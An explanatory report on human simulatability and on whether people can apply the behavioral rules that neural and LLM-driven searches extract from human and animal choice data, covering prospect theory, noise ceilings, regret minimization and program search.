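# Human simulatability as a test of whether a discovered behavioral rule is understood

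## What it means to simulate a rule

Human simulatability is the degree to which a person given a model, or an explanation of it, can work out the model's output for a new input. Machine-learning researchers proposed the idea in the 2010s, when many of their colleagues called models "interpretable" without defining the word. It has since become relevant to psychology and economics, where neural networks trained on records of human decisions now predict those decisions better than hand-written theories. It is often unclear whether anyone understands the patterns these networks have learned. One way to check is to express a pattern in words or symbols, give it to people, and see whether they can work out what it predicts in new cases.

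### Three models and one gamble

Suppose a person can have $40 for sure or take a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The simplest model is that the person picks the option with the higher expected value. The expected value of an option A is the sum of its payoffs x_i, each multiplied by its probability p_i, or V(A) = Σ x_i p_i. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, which is more than $40, so the model predicts that the person gambles.

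Real people tend to be more cautious. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 25 graduate students a long series of choices between gambles and sure amounts. When the chance of winning was a half or more, all 25 mostly preferred the safe side. Prospect theory, the model that the two psychologists had developed to describe such behavior, still multiplies and adds, but it first bends both the money and the probabilities. For gains it uses two functions:

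v(x) = x^α

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here x is an amount of money won and v(x) is its value to the person. The exponent α sets how quickly the value of extra money diminishes. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate was 0.88, so $100 is worth somewhat less than twice as much to the person as $50. The stated probability is p, and w(p) is its weight in the decision. How far the weights depart from the probabilities depends on γ. At the median estimate of 0.61, small probabilities get more weight than their stated values, and moderate and large ones get less. If α and γ are both 1, the rule reduces to expected value.

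The gamble is then worth w(0.5) × v(100), since winning nothing adds nothing, and the sure $40 is worth v(40), since certainty has a weight of 1. With the median estimates, the sure $40 is worth more, though calculating this by hand requires raising several numbers to fractional powers. This is consistent with the students' own answers, since the median sure amount they treated as equal to a 50% chance of $100 was $36.

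The third model is a trained network. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained several networks on them. The least constrained network takes every payoff and probability of both options as input and returns P(A), the probability that a person picks option A. For the $100 gamble it might return 0.4. Nobody could predict that number by looking at the network's weights; they would have to run the network. On new problems, it correctly predicted the majority choice 84.81% of the time, compared with 82.33% for a version of prospect theory whose two curves the researchers had also fitted with networks. Peterson and colleagues concede that the more accurate model offers limited psychological insight.

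All three are *choice models*: functions that take a decision problem and return the choice, or the probability of each choice, that people are expected to make. Expected value and prospect theory produce values, and a common formula turns these into probabilities:

P(A) = e^(ηV(A)) / (e^(ηV(A)) + e^(ηV(B)))

The parameter η sets how reliably people choose the option with the higher value. At η = 0, they choose either option with equal probability. If the gamble has an expected value of 50 and the alternative has one of 40, then at η = 0.1 the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that they choose the gamble.

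A *neural choice model* is a neural network trained on records of human choices. These models now cover much more than choices between pairs of gambles. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a large language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized models, including prospect theory, in all but one of the experiments they compared.

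In this report, a *rule* is a statement of a choice model, in words, equations or code, that a person could try to apply. "Take the option with the higher expected value" is a rule, and so are the two prospect theory formulas with their parameters. A neural choice model does not come with a rule, so someone has to write one.

### How well any model can predict people

No choice model will be right about everybody. Suppose 100 people face the gamble and 60 of them take the $40. A model that uses only the payoffs and probabilities must make the same prediction for all 100, so it can be right about at most 60. People also don't always repeat their own choices. When Tversky and Kahneman had the same students value six of the gambles again in a later session, the two sets of valuations had an average correlation of only .55. The *noise ceiling* is the best predictive score any model could reach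 given this inconsistency.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this into a measure. They start from the error of an ideal predictor, one that gives the best possible answer to each problem using only the information in it. This is the irreducible error. The completeness of a theory is then

(error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − irreducible error).

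In the imaginary sample, a coin toss is wrong 50 times in 100 and the ideal predictor is wrong 40 times. Prospect theory, which picks the $40, is also wrong 40 times, so it is 100% complete on this problem. Expected value is wrong 60 times, which is worse than the coin. On real data about how people value lotteries, Fudenberg and colleagues found the 1992 version of prospect theory to be 95% complete. Its mean squared error was 67.38, which is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest achievable error.

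The ceiling is an estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues approximate the ideal predictor with a lookup table that stores the best answer for each distinct problem, which requires many responses per problem. The ceiling also depends on the information a model receives, because facts about the individuals might separate the 60 from the 40. Neuroscientists use similar noise ceilings to judge models of brain activity. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods underestimate the true ceiling in different settings. If estimates for choice data err the same way, a model that seems to have captured everything predictable may still have missed some predictable behavior.

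### From a definition to a task

The usual definition of simulatability comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". On the $100 gamble, expected value is easily simulatable, the network is not, and prospect theory is somewhere in between.

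Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective and pointed out that a large model can take little work to use. A full decision tree ten yes-or-no questions deep has 1,024 endpoints, too many to keep in mind, but any one case needs only ten answers. Lipton also denied that any family of models is interpretable by nature, since a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

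Researchers still label models by family. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen methods on 216 datasets and classed decision trees and symbolic regression (software that searches for an equation to fit the data) as simulatable. They relied on structural stand-ins such as tree size because human judgments of interpretability are subjective and hard to compare across kinds of model. That is sensible for a study of that scale, but it leaves open whether a person could simulate any particular tree or equation.

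Prospect theory shows why the label "interpretable" can mislead. *Mind the (DH) Gap! (2026)*, a comparison of risky choices by people and language models, treats it as an interpretable model with parameters for risk preference, loss aversion, probability weighting and decisiveness. Lipton distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires only that each part of a model have an intuitive meaning. A reader who knows what α and γ mean can tell that prospect theory's prediction tilts toward the sure $40, but can't tell from those meanings alone whether it tilts far enough to choose the $40 over a gamble worth $50 on average.

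Lipton's definition did not include an experiment, but *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two tasks that researchers could give to people.

In *forward simulation*, a person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. If the explanation is the expected value rule and the input is the choice between the $100 gamble and $40, the right answer is "the gamble". This is true even if nearly everyone would take the $40, because Doshi-Velez and Kim score the answer against the model's output, "regardless of the true output".

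In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also learns the model's output for one input and then has to reason about a change. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked what would have to change to get a different output. For the expected value rule, the sure amount has to rise above $50. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the change themselves and asked people for the new output, because this is easier to run on a large scale than collecting people's own edits. In their version, a person would be told that the rule picks the gamble over $40 and asked what it picks if the sure amount is $60. Most later work follows this form, and the term has that meaning here. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets it out formally. A predictor first sees the original input x, the model's output y and the altered input x_cf, and guesses the new output. It then guesses again with an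 explanation e added, and any improvement is the explanation's contribution.

These tasks require less than Lipton did, since a person may reach the right output by any route. With the median parameters, prospect theory always values a 50% chance of a prize at about 37% of that prize. A reader who has noticed this can simulate the model's choice between any such gamble and a sure amount without calculating a fractional power. There is also no agreed way to score the answers. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas (2020)* reports that no specific protocol exists. Its own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from the true value. A reader who answers 0.45 when the network returns 0.55 is wrong by the first measure but close by the second.

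### Michie's three criteria

The idea that a machine's discoveries should be useful to people is older than the term "simulatability". In 1988, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the *weak* criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the *strong* criterion, it must also state what it has learned in symbolic form. To meet the *ultra-strong* criterion, it must also teach its hypothesis to a human, who must then perform better than a human who studied only the training data.

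A network that predicts choices between gambles better with each new batch of data meets the weak criterion. A computer that wrote out the prospect theory formulas from the same records would meet the strong one. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, people who had learned those formulas would have to predict choices better than people who had only studied the records. No one documented a test of this criterion until about thirty years after Michie proposed it. His comparison group is hard to beat because some patterns are simple enough for people to find without help.

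Under Michie's standard, the learner has to get better at the task itself, which here means predicting what people choose. In forward simulation, the learner has to predict the model's output instead. When the model is wrong about people, a learner who matches it passes the forward simulation test but predicts people's choices incorrectly.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Someone who "understands" a discovered rule might be able to do any of the following.

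| Ability | Question about the gamble | What decides whether the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people choose | Will most people take the $40? | Records of human choices |
| Predicting what the model outputs | Which option does the model pick? | The model's output |
| Stating the rule | How does the model get from payoffs and probabilities to a choice? | Whether the statement, when applied, gives the model's outputs |
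| Explaining why the rule holds | Why does a probability of 0.5 count for less than 0.5? | Further evidence about how people decide |

A simulation test directly measures how well a person can predict the model's outputs. A fixed model returns the same output for the same problem every time, so a careful reader of a clear rule could get every case right. The noise ceiling, which comes from people's inconsistency, limits how well a model can predict people but does not limit this score.

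A reader can sometimes predict a model's choice from knowledge of people, without understanding the model. Someone who ignores the prospect theory formulas and imagines what a friend would do will probably say "$40" and be correct, though the same guess would be wrong under the expected value rule. Hase and Bansal guarded against this kind of shortcut in their experiments by balancing the test cases between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong, so that guessing the true answer gave no advantage.

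Stating a rule is a separate skill from simulating it. Someone might learn from long practice to guess a network's outputs without being able to explain how, and a student can copy out the formula for w(p) correctly but apply it wrongly every time.

Explaining why a rule holds goes furthest beyond what the test requires. Tversky and Kahneman explained the shape of w(p) by proposing that people notice a change in probability most when it is near impossibility or certainty. A reader with a calculator can apply the formula without knowing this explanation. Peterson and colleagues expected that human ingenuity would still be needed to turn their model, which describes choices, into an account of the mental process behind them. Some psychologists doubt that a model needs to be interpretable to be worth having. *Putting Psychology to the Test* argues for judging models by how well they predict,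 and questions the assumption that interpretability is valuable in itself.

Hase and Bansal think a good score indicates that a person understands why the model produces its outputs, beyond being able to predict them. This is reasonable for a rule like expected value, because the calculation is the reason for the output. But understanding the rule does not mean understanding why people choose as they do. A reader can know exactly why the expected value rule picks the $100 gamble without knowing why most of Tversky and Kahneman's students would have taken the $40.

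## Stating what a neural choice model has found

When a network predicts choices better than prospect theory does, people's choices must contain some pattern that the theory misses, but the better score does not show what that pattern is. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models related to Centaur and concluded that such models are useful for estimating the noise ceiling but do not explain how a person arrives at a choice.

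Researchers have tried several ways to put what a network has learned into words. Some loosen a theory in stages until it predicts as well as the network, or revise it by studying the cases where the network predicts better. Others put networks inside a theory, or train networks small enough that a diagram can show what they do. With all of these methods, the sentence describing the finding may be much less specific than the model whose predictions were scored, and a reader who has only the sentence may not be able to predict anything with it.

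### Loosening a theory in stages

Peterson and colleagues analyzed choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set, and released the data as choices13k. With that many problems, they could replace the hand-written parts of a theory with small networks, remove its assumptions one at a time, and see how much each assumption had reduced accuracy.

Peterson and colleagues began with expected utility theory, in which a person transforms the payoffs by a curve u but takes the probabilities as they are: V(A) = Σ u(x_i) p_i. Economists usually pick a formula for u, but here a neural network learned its shape from the data. Prospect theory adds a second learned curve, π, for the probabilities: V(A) = Σ u(x_i) π(p_i). The next model could combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, provided that it valued each gamble separately. The last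 model dropped that condition and took both gambles as input together.

| Model | What it can do | Majority choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Bend payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Bend payoffs and probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Bend both, in a way that varies with the pair of gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Use all the information about both gambles in any way | 84.81% |

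Valuing each gamble freely but separately improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. Letting the model see both gambles together brought the largest improvement of all. This suggests that what a gamble is worth to people depends on what they could have instead, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. None of 21 other published theories that the team tested predicted better than prospect theory. One strong rival from earlier contests, BEAST, combines expected value with several kinds of mental simulation, and it also fell short of the network once there was enough data. (Hand-built theories can still help a machine. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) describes a hybrid, BEAST-GB, that predicts well in experimental settings it has not seen and has helped to improve BEAST itself.)

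Peterson and colleagues then tested which parts of the context mattered. Predictions barely improved when they let the value of a payoff depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but improved markedly when they let it depend on the payoffs in both gambles. Also letting the treatment of each probability depend on the other probabilities added little. They summarize that people roughly multiply payoffs by probabilities and add the results, but first transform the payoffs and probabilities in ways that depend on both gambles, especially on the payoffs.

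The mixture of theories was their attempt to put this into a more familiar form. It has two payoff curves, one of which treats gains and losses alike while the other gives losses extra weight. It also has two probability curves, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that inflates small ones. Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths (2023), in *To each their own theory*, write it as

V(A) = Σ_i [Σ_j ω_j u_j(x_i)] [Σ_k ω_k π_k(p_i)]

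The weights ω_j and ω_k determine how much each curve counts. Two neural networks set these weights using both gambles as input, so the weights change from one pair of gambles to the next. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model doesn't use the curves and predicts the same choice probability for every such pair.

The mixture is only 0.66 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained network at predicting majority choices, and its squared error is no higher. But these results are for the whole model, including the two networks that set the weights. Peterson and colleagues report no test of whether a reader could predict anything from the mixture or from their summary of it.

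### What "it depends on context" leaves out

Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, later summarized the 2021 result in one sentence: a version of prospect theory in which loss aversion and probability weighting depend on context can predict choices as well as an unconstrained network. This is true and corrects a mistake in earlier theories, but someone who has learned it still cannot say whether people will take the $100 gamble or the $40.

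A simplified mixture with one payoff curve and two probability curves shows why. The payoff curve is Tversky and Kahneman's x^0.88. The first probability curve leaves 0.5 at 0.5, and the second, also Tversky and Kahneman's, lowers it to about 0.42. The curves that Peterson and colleagues' networks learned have somewhat different shapes. The gamble is worth more than the sure $40 only if the probability of winning counts for more than about 0.45, so the first curve predicts the gamble and the second predicts the $40. A blend predicts the gamble if the first curve gets more than about a third of the weight.

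A reader who knows that the blend depends on context knows that this weight matters but cannot find it. Learning which features matter does not help much either. Peterson and colleagues found that the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the variability of the payoffs were the best predictors of which payoff curve the model used. For the probability curves, the best predictors were the smallest payoff and the number of losses. To use these findings, a reader would need to know whether each feature raises or lowers the weights and by how much, and that information is in the two networks.

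One part of the mixture does let a reader make predictions without a computer. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the reader can see that and predict that most people will take it. But almost anyone would predict this without the rule.

The finding also describes people in the aggregate. Peterson, Mancoridis and Griffiths fitted 23 models to the choices of 300 individuals. The mixture was the best model for more people than any other, but most of the models were best for at least one person. So even a reader who could work out the weights for the $100 gamble would be predicting the choices of a group, and might be wrong about a given person.

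### Reading the cases that a theory gets wrong

Another approach starts with a theory that people can already follow and uses the network to find the theory's mistakes. Researchers often improve a theory by looking at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data, but in a very large data set, many of those cases are flukes. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed this approach to solve that problem in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*.

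Let f(x) be the true tendency in case x, and let the observed behavior be y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². If the theory predicts g(x), its average squared error is

E[(y − g(x))²] = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] + σ²

Only the first term on the right is due to the theory. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compare the theory with the predictions of a trained network instead of with the raw data. Once the network has been trained on enough data for its own error to be small relative to the noise, a large gap between its predictions and the theory's probably marks a case that the theory should have got right. They call the method *scientific regret minimization* because the theory should "regret" only errors that it could have avoided.

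They tried the method on about 15 million judgments from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should hit. In each of these judgments, an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory adds up a value for each person or animal on a side and adjusts the total for whether saving that side means swerving and whether its members are crossing illegally. The theory has 22 parameters, compared with more than 3,000 in the network.

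The theory disagreed most with the data on a dilemma with four humans in the car's path and a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 participants, 99.4% had apparently chosen to kill the humans, while the theory predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues checked 44 similar dilemmas and found that 11.3% to 25.5% of people killed the humans in those. The 99.4% result was therefore almost certainly noise, which a researcher who trusted the raw data would have tried to explain.

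The largest gaps between theory and network were more useful. Many involved a human crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. In one of them, 30% of people let the car hit the human. The network predicted 27%. The theory predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between the human and the animal. The researchers concluded that people follow a separate principle of saving humans over animals, and added it to the theory. They then added principles about age, sex, social status and other differences between the groups, followed by combinations of these with the crossing signal and the car's position.

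After four rounds, the theory's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. Its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, was 0.830, against the network's 0.833. For comparison, the team ran an automatic procedure that started from all the two-way and three-way combinations of the original features. It kept 181 features and reached 75.8% accuracy. Principles like "humans before animals" would have required combinations of at least twenty features, so a search limited to three-way combinations could not find them, though a person looking at the cases could.

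Agrawal and colleagues describe the final model as "entirely interpretable" and publish all 211 of its weights, but the weights are easy to misread. The weight for a man is 0.339 and the weight for a dog is 0.333, which looks as if people value the two about equally. The preference for humans is in a separate weight, "Humans vs. Animals", which is 1.034, and other weights modify that preference depending on who is crossing legally and where the car is. Even a choice between one man and one dog involves at least eight weights. A reader who looks up what each weight refers to can still get the prediction wrong by overlooking one.

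Their specific findings are easier to use. One is that people are less willing to save a criminal over a dog than to save other humans over a dog. A reader can use this to predict the direction of the difference in any new dilemma of that kind, and a new experiment supported it. When the human was crossing legally in the car's path, for instance, 65% of participants saved the criminal and 88% saved a homeless man.

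Another finding was that people make allowances for children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. Three of the four differences the team expected in the new experiment were statistically significant. However, the supplementary tables show children with an adult being saved more often in the new experiment and less often in the original data. This may be a labeling mistake, but the numbers as printed do not support the claim.

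The participants in these experiments made their own moral choices. Nobody gave them the model or its principles and asked them to predict what it, or other people, would choose. The experiments therefore test whether the findings are true of people, not whether a reader can use them to predict choices.

### Handing the revision to a language model

The slow part of this method is that someone has to look through the list of errors until a pattern appears. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) gave that job to a language model. They used Centaur as the reference network, so they did not need to train a new one for the task.

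Participants chose between two fictitious products after seeing which of the products each of four experts approved of. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The researchers started with simple strategies written as short Python programs. One strategy adds up the approvals, each weighted by the expert's reliability. Another, "take the best", follows the most reliable expert who approved of only one product. In each round, the system collected the choices that Centaur predicted noticeably better than the program did. It gave these choices and the program's code to the language model Qwen3, which returned a revised program. The researchers stopped after five rounds.

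Oh and Gobet scored the programs by AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, with lower scores being better. Centaur scored 72.5. The discovered programs averaged 80.72, and the best one scored 71.73. Its slight advantage over Centaur calls for some caution, because it was the best of 30 runs and AIC does not penalize searching through many possible programs. Oh and Gobet add that models like Centaur give reliable ceilings only for the types of experiment in their training data, so the method could mislead on an unfamiliar task.

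Binz and colleagues describe the recurring discovery as an adaptive increase in the weight of the best expert, which lets a program fall anywhere between the two starting strategies, take-the-best and weighted adding. Suppose that the best expert approves only of product A and the other three approve only of product B. Take-the-best picks A. Weighted adding picks B, since 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1 is more than 0.9. A program that gives the best expert extra weight picks A if it multiplies that expert's weight by more than about 2.3, and B if it multiplies it by less. The description doesn't say how large the increase is, so a reader can't use it to predict the choice when the two starting strategies disagree.

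The program itself does determine the answer in this case, once someone has fitted its parameters to a participant. It is a rule in the sense used here, because a person could try to work through the code. The researchers had instructed Qwen3 to return code without elaborating, so the verbal description is their own interpretation of the code. They did not test whether other readers could predict the program's output from either the code or the description.

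### Putting networks inside a theory

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, kept the structure of a theory but replaced its fixed numbers with neural networks. They studied 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games in which two players each choose between two options, and both choices together determine what each player receives.

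In the theory, a player estimates what the opponent will do, works out the expected utility of each option, and usually chooses the better one. The last step uses the same formula as the models of gambles, with expected utilities as the values, so a low η again means noisy choices. The number k is how many steps ahead the player reasons. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent chooses at random, and a level-2 player assumes that the opponent is at level 1. Another parameter represents how noisy the player expects the opponent's choices to be.

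Zhu and colleagues measured each model's completeness on a scale where random guessing is 0% and an unconstrained network is 100%. Because the top of the scale is a network's score, the true ceiling could be higher. Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's, reached 22%. A theory with level-1 reasoning, noise and risk aversion reached 82%. Completeness rose to 96% when reasoning was fixed at level 2 and networks set both noise parameters separately for each game, and to 97% when a network also set the mix of reasoning levels.

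The remaining 3% is larger than it sounds. In the preprint of the study, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) report a mean squared error of 0.0096 for the theory-based 97% model, nearly a third higher than the unconstrained network's 0.0073. Random guessing has such a high error, 0.0875, that any reasonable model achieves most of the network's improvement over it.

The paper reports that people's ability to respond optimally and to reason about others depends heavily on context, particularly on how complex the game is. "Context" here means the payoff table itself, and "each configuration serves as its own context". On that definition, saying that behavior depends on context means only that it may differ between any two games with different payoffs, which does not help a reader predict behavior in a new game.

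The part about complexity is more informative. Suppose option A has an expected utility 5 points higher than option B. If η is 0.5, the formula predicts that 92% of players choose A. If the game is harder and η is 0.1, it predicts 62%. So a reader who can tell that a game is complex can predict that choices will be closer to an even split. But A remains more popular among level-1 players at any positive η, so a reader can identify the more popular option from the expected utilities alone. At higher levels, the player's view of the opponent's noise affects the expected utilities and can change which option has the higher one.

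Zhu and colleagues built an index from features of the payoff table so that others could judge a game's complexity without the network. The index gives the most weight to inequality between the players' best payoffs, which makes a game more complex, and to an equilibrium that is best for both players, which makes it simpler. Other features include how much the payoffs vary and how many steps of reasoning the game requires. The researchers normalized each feature across the games in their data, so someone with a single payoff table also needs to know how these features vary in other games to calculate the index.

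The index captures only part of what the networks learned. It explains 33% of the variation in players' own noise, and a similar regression explains just 2% of the variation in the noise they expect from opponents. The preprint claims that people's reasoning about others depends on the game, but the readable features show almost nothing about how. The completeness scores of 96% and 97% come from models that contain networks, and no model in the preprint's long comparison replaces a network with the index.

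In a follow-up experiment with 500 new games, players took longer and reported less confidence when the index was higher, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.24. This supports the idea that the index measures difficulty. None of the players used the index to predict how someone else would play.

### Shrinking the network until it can be drawn

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, took the most direct route by making the network small enough to inspect. A recurrent network carries information from one trial to the next, so it can model how an animal or person learns from rewards. Their networks often had only one to four units, each storing a single number.

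In one task, monkeys repeatedly chose between two options. One paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the odds swapped without warning. A one-unit network of this task can summarize everything it has retained about a monkey's past trials as a single preference,

L = log(P(A₁) / P(A₂))

where P(A₁) and P(A₂) are the probabilities of choosing each option. At L = 0 the two are equally likely, and at L = 1 the first has a probability of 73%. On each trial, one of four things can happen: the monkey chooses either option and gets a reward or doesn't. Ji-An and colleagues drew a curve for each of these, with the current preference on the horizontal axis and the change in preference on the vertical axis.

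Such a graph almost completely describes the model. To predict the next choice, a reader finds the current preference, picks the curve for what just happened, reads off the change and adds it to the preference. This doesn't require understanding the network's weights. The curves also show effects that standard learning models miss, such as a learning rate that changes with the strength of the current preference.

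Two units predicted the monkeys' choices best, and the researchers found a pattern that can be stated in one sentence. When a monkey chose an option and got no reward, the value of that option drifted toward the value of the other option, rather than toward zero as in standard models.

Suppose the first option has a value of 0.8 and the second 0.3. The monkey tries the second and gets nothing. In the usual model, the second option's value moves a fifth of the way toward zero, to 0.24, and the monkey should be less inclined to try that option again. If the value instead moves a fifth of the way toward the first option's value, it rises to 0.40, and the monkey should be more inclined to try it again. A reader can make this prediction without a computer. To predict how often the monkey switches, the reader would also need the size of the drift and the formula that turns values into choices,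 but both are single, fixed parts of a short model.

Ji-An and colleagues checked that the sentence captured most of what the network had learned. They added the drift to a standard learning model, and the expanded model predicted nearly as well as the two-unit network, which itself did as well as much larger networks. The phrase "depends on context" cannot be checked this way, because it gives nothing definite to add to a model.

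Some of the patterns appeared in many animals, but others appeared in only one. People's choices were harder to compress. In three human tasks with more options or stages, networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best. Networks with two to four units still beat standard models with the same number of internal variables, but a researcher who wants the best predictions for people has to give up the simple drawing. For the larger networks, Ji-An and colleagues approximated each step with a linear equation and interpreted its coefficients. They used only data from earlier studies and ran no behavioral experiments, so the graphs and the drift rule have not been tested with readers either.

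### When a readable version is hard to find

These methods work only if a readable version exists and someone can find it. Reichman and colleagues point out that finding one can be much harder than finding a good predictor. Their example is a simple kind of rule that predicts "yes" if an option has at least a certain number of the features that count. A person might buy a car if it has at least two of the three features that matter to them.

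Every feature in such a rule has a weight of either 1 or 0, so a reader can apply the rule by counting. But finding the right set of features from examples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case as the number of features grows. If the weights can be any real numbers, standard methods quickly find a rule that fits the same examples. That rule predicts well, but its weights might be 0.37 and 1.92, so it no longer gives a simple list of the features that matter.

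This result is about the worst case. With four features there are only 16 possible sets, and a computer can try them all. The result also applies to rules of a form chosen in advance, and rules of a different form might be easier to find. But it means that an accurate network doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract the kind of rule they want from it. Some researchers now skip the extraction and have a computer search directly for a program or an equation that fits the choices.

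## Reading rules written by automated search

A direct search produces the rule itself, so nobody has to translate a network into words afterwards. Researchers who search this way usually call the resulting programs interpretable, but they have mostly supported that claim by measuring the code rather than by testing whether readers understand it.

### How the search works

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, looked for programs that predict how humans, rats and fruit flies learn from rewards when choosing repeatedly between options. The team adapted FunSearch, a method from *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. Predicting choices is such a problem, because a computer can quickly check how much probability a program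 assigned to the choices the subjects made.

The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and a few earlier programs with their scores, and writes a modified program.
2. An optimizer fits the new program's parameters to recorded choices.
3. The system scores the fitted program on how well it predicts choices.
4. The best programs go into the pool that supplies examples for later prompts.

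Suppose an early program updates the value of an option by the standard learning rule, new value = old value + a × (reward − old value), where a is the learning rate. If a is 0.2, the old value is 0.5 and the reward is 1, the new value is 0.6. The language model might change the form of the rule by using one learning rate when the reward is above the old value and another when it is below. The optimizer then finds the best values for the two rates, and the change is kept if it improves the score.

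The discovered programs predicted choices better than the best existing cognitive model for each species. According to *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), a thread announcing the work, they also matched a fully trained recurrent network. At an earlier stage, a simple neural network still predicted rats' choices significantly better than the discovered programs did, as Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues reported in *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (2025). They also found that prompts describing the data and suggesting a reinforcement-learning approach led to better programs. The search therefore draws on theories the language model learned in training, which is one reason its programs contain familiar terms such as "learning rate".

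### What the word "interpretable" rests on

Castro and colleagues write that their programs "can readily be interpreted as hypotheses" about cognition, but they add in the thread that they selected their final programs mostly on accuracy. In a more guarded conference abstract on the rat data, *Automated discovery of interpretable cognitive programs underlying reward-guided behavior*, Castro and 13 co-authors (2025) wrote that "some programs are hard to parse", while others gave intriguing insights. An expert who studies a program until it suggests a hypothesis has learned something from it, but a new reader might still be unable to work out the program's next output.

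Other teams made simplicity part of the search. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes three candidate models in each of ten rounds and gets back their scores on the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the likelihood of the recorded choices under the model. As with AIC, lower scores are better and extra parameters count against a model. However, BIC does not penalize program length, so a one-line program and a hundred-line program with the same number of parameters get the same penalty.

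For this reason, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used a measure of the code itself. They applied AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, to 129,087 moves that 411 people had made in games of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. AlphaEvolve scored each program on its predictions and on its *Halstead effort*, a software-engineering estimate of the time it takes to understand and write a program. The measure counts operators, such as plus signs, and operands, such as variables and numbers:

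Volume = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)

Difficulty = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)

Effort = Difficulty × Volume

N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands. The line v = p * x, which multiplies a payoff by its probability, has an effort of about 12. Prospect theory's probability-weighting formula has an effort of about 376 if brackets don't count.

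This ranking is sensible, but Halstead effort measures reading and writing code, and a person who simulates a program has to carry it out. The lines v = x**2 and v = x**0.88 have the same effort, though most people can square 100 in their heads and few can raise it to the power 0.88. A single function call can also stand for dozens of multiplications. (Experiments on what makes a rule laborious for people come later.)

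Wang and colleagues plotted the programs that no other program beat on both accuracy and simplicity, called the Pareto frontier. They then chose the simplest program whose accuracy was within 0.005 of the best. Accuracy here is roughly the probability a program assigned to the move the player actually made, so random guessing scores one third. The best program for human players predicted about as well as a recurrent network. The researchers say that optimizing Halstead effort made the programs more interpretable. Their prompt told the language model that scores would depend on "how understandable they are to a fellow scientist", but they measured this with the Halstead formula. To find out which ideas the programs on the frontier contained, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written the programs, summarize the code.

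*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a similar system, DataDIVER, which also optimizes short programs for fit and simplicity. Its abstract calls the programs "readily understandable by human scientists", but a measure of simplicity cannot establish that people can understand them.

DisCo, a system by Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, checks the structure of a program instead of its length. A filter called the Validator looks for four faults:

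- The program gives different outputs for the same input.
- It uses the choice that it is supposed to predict.
- Its prediction changes when later data change.
- It counts backwards from the end of the data, which can let the last trial influence the first prediction.

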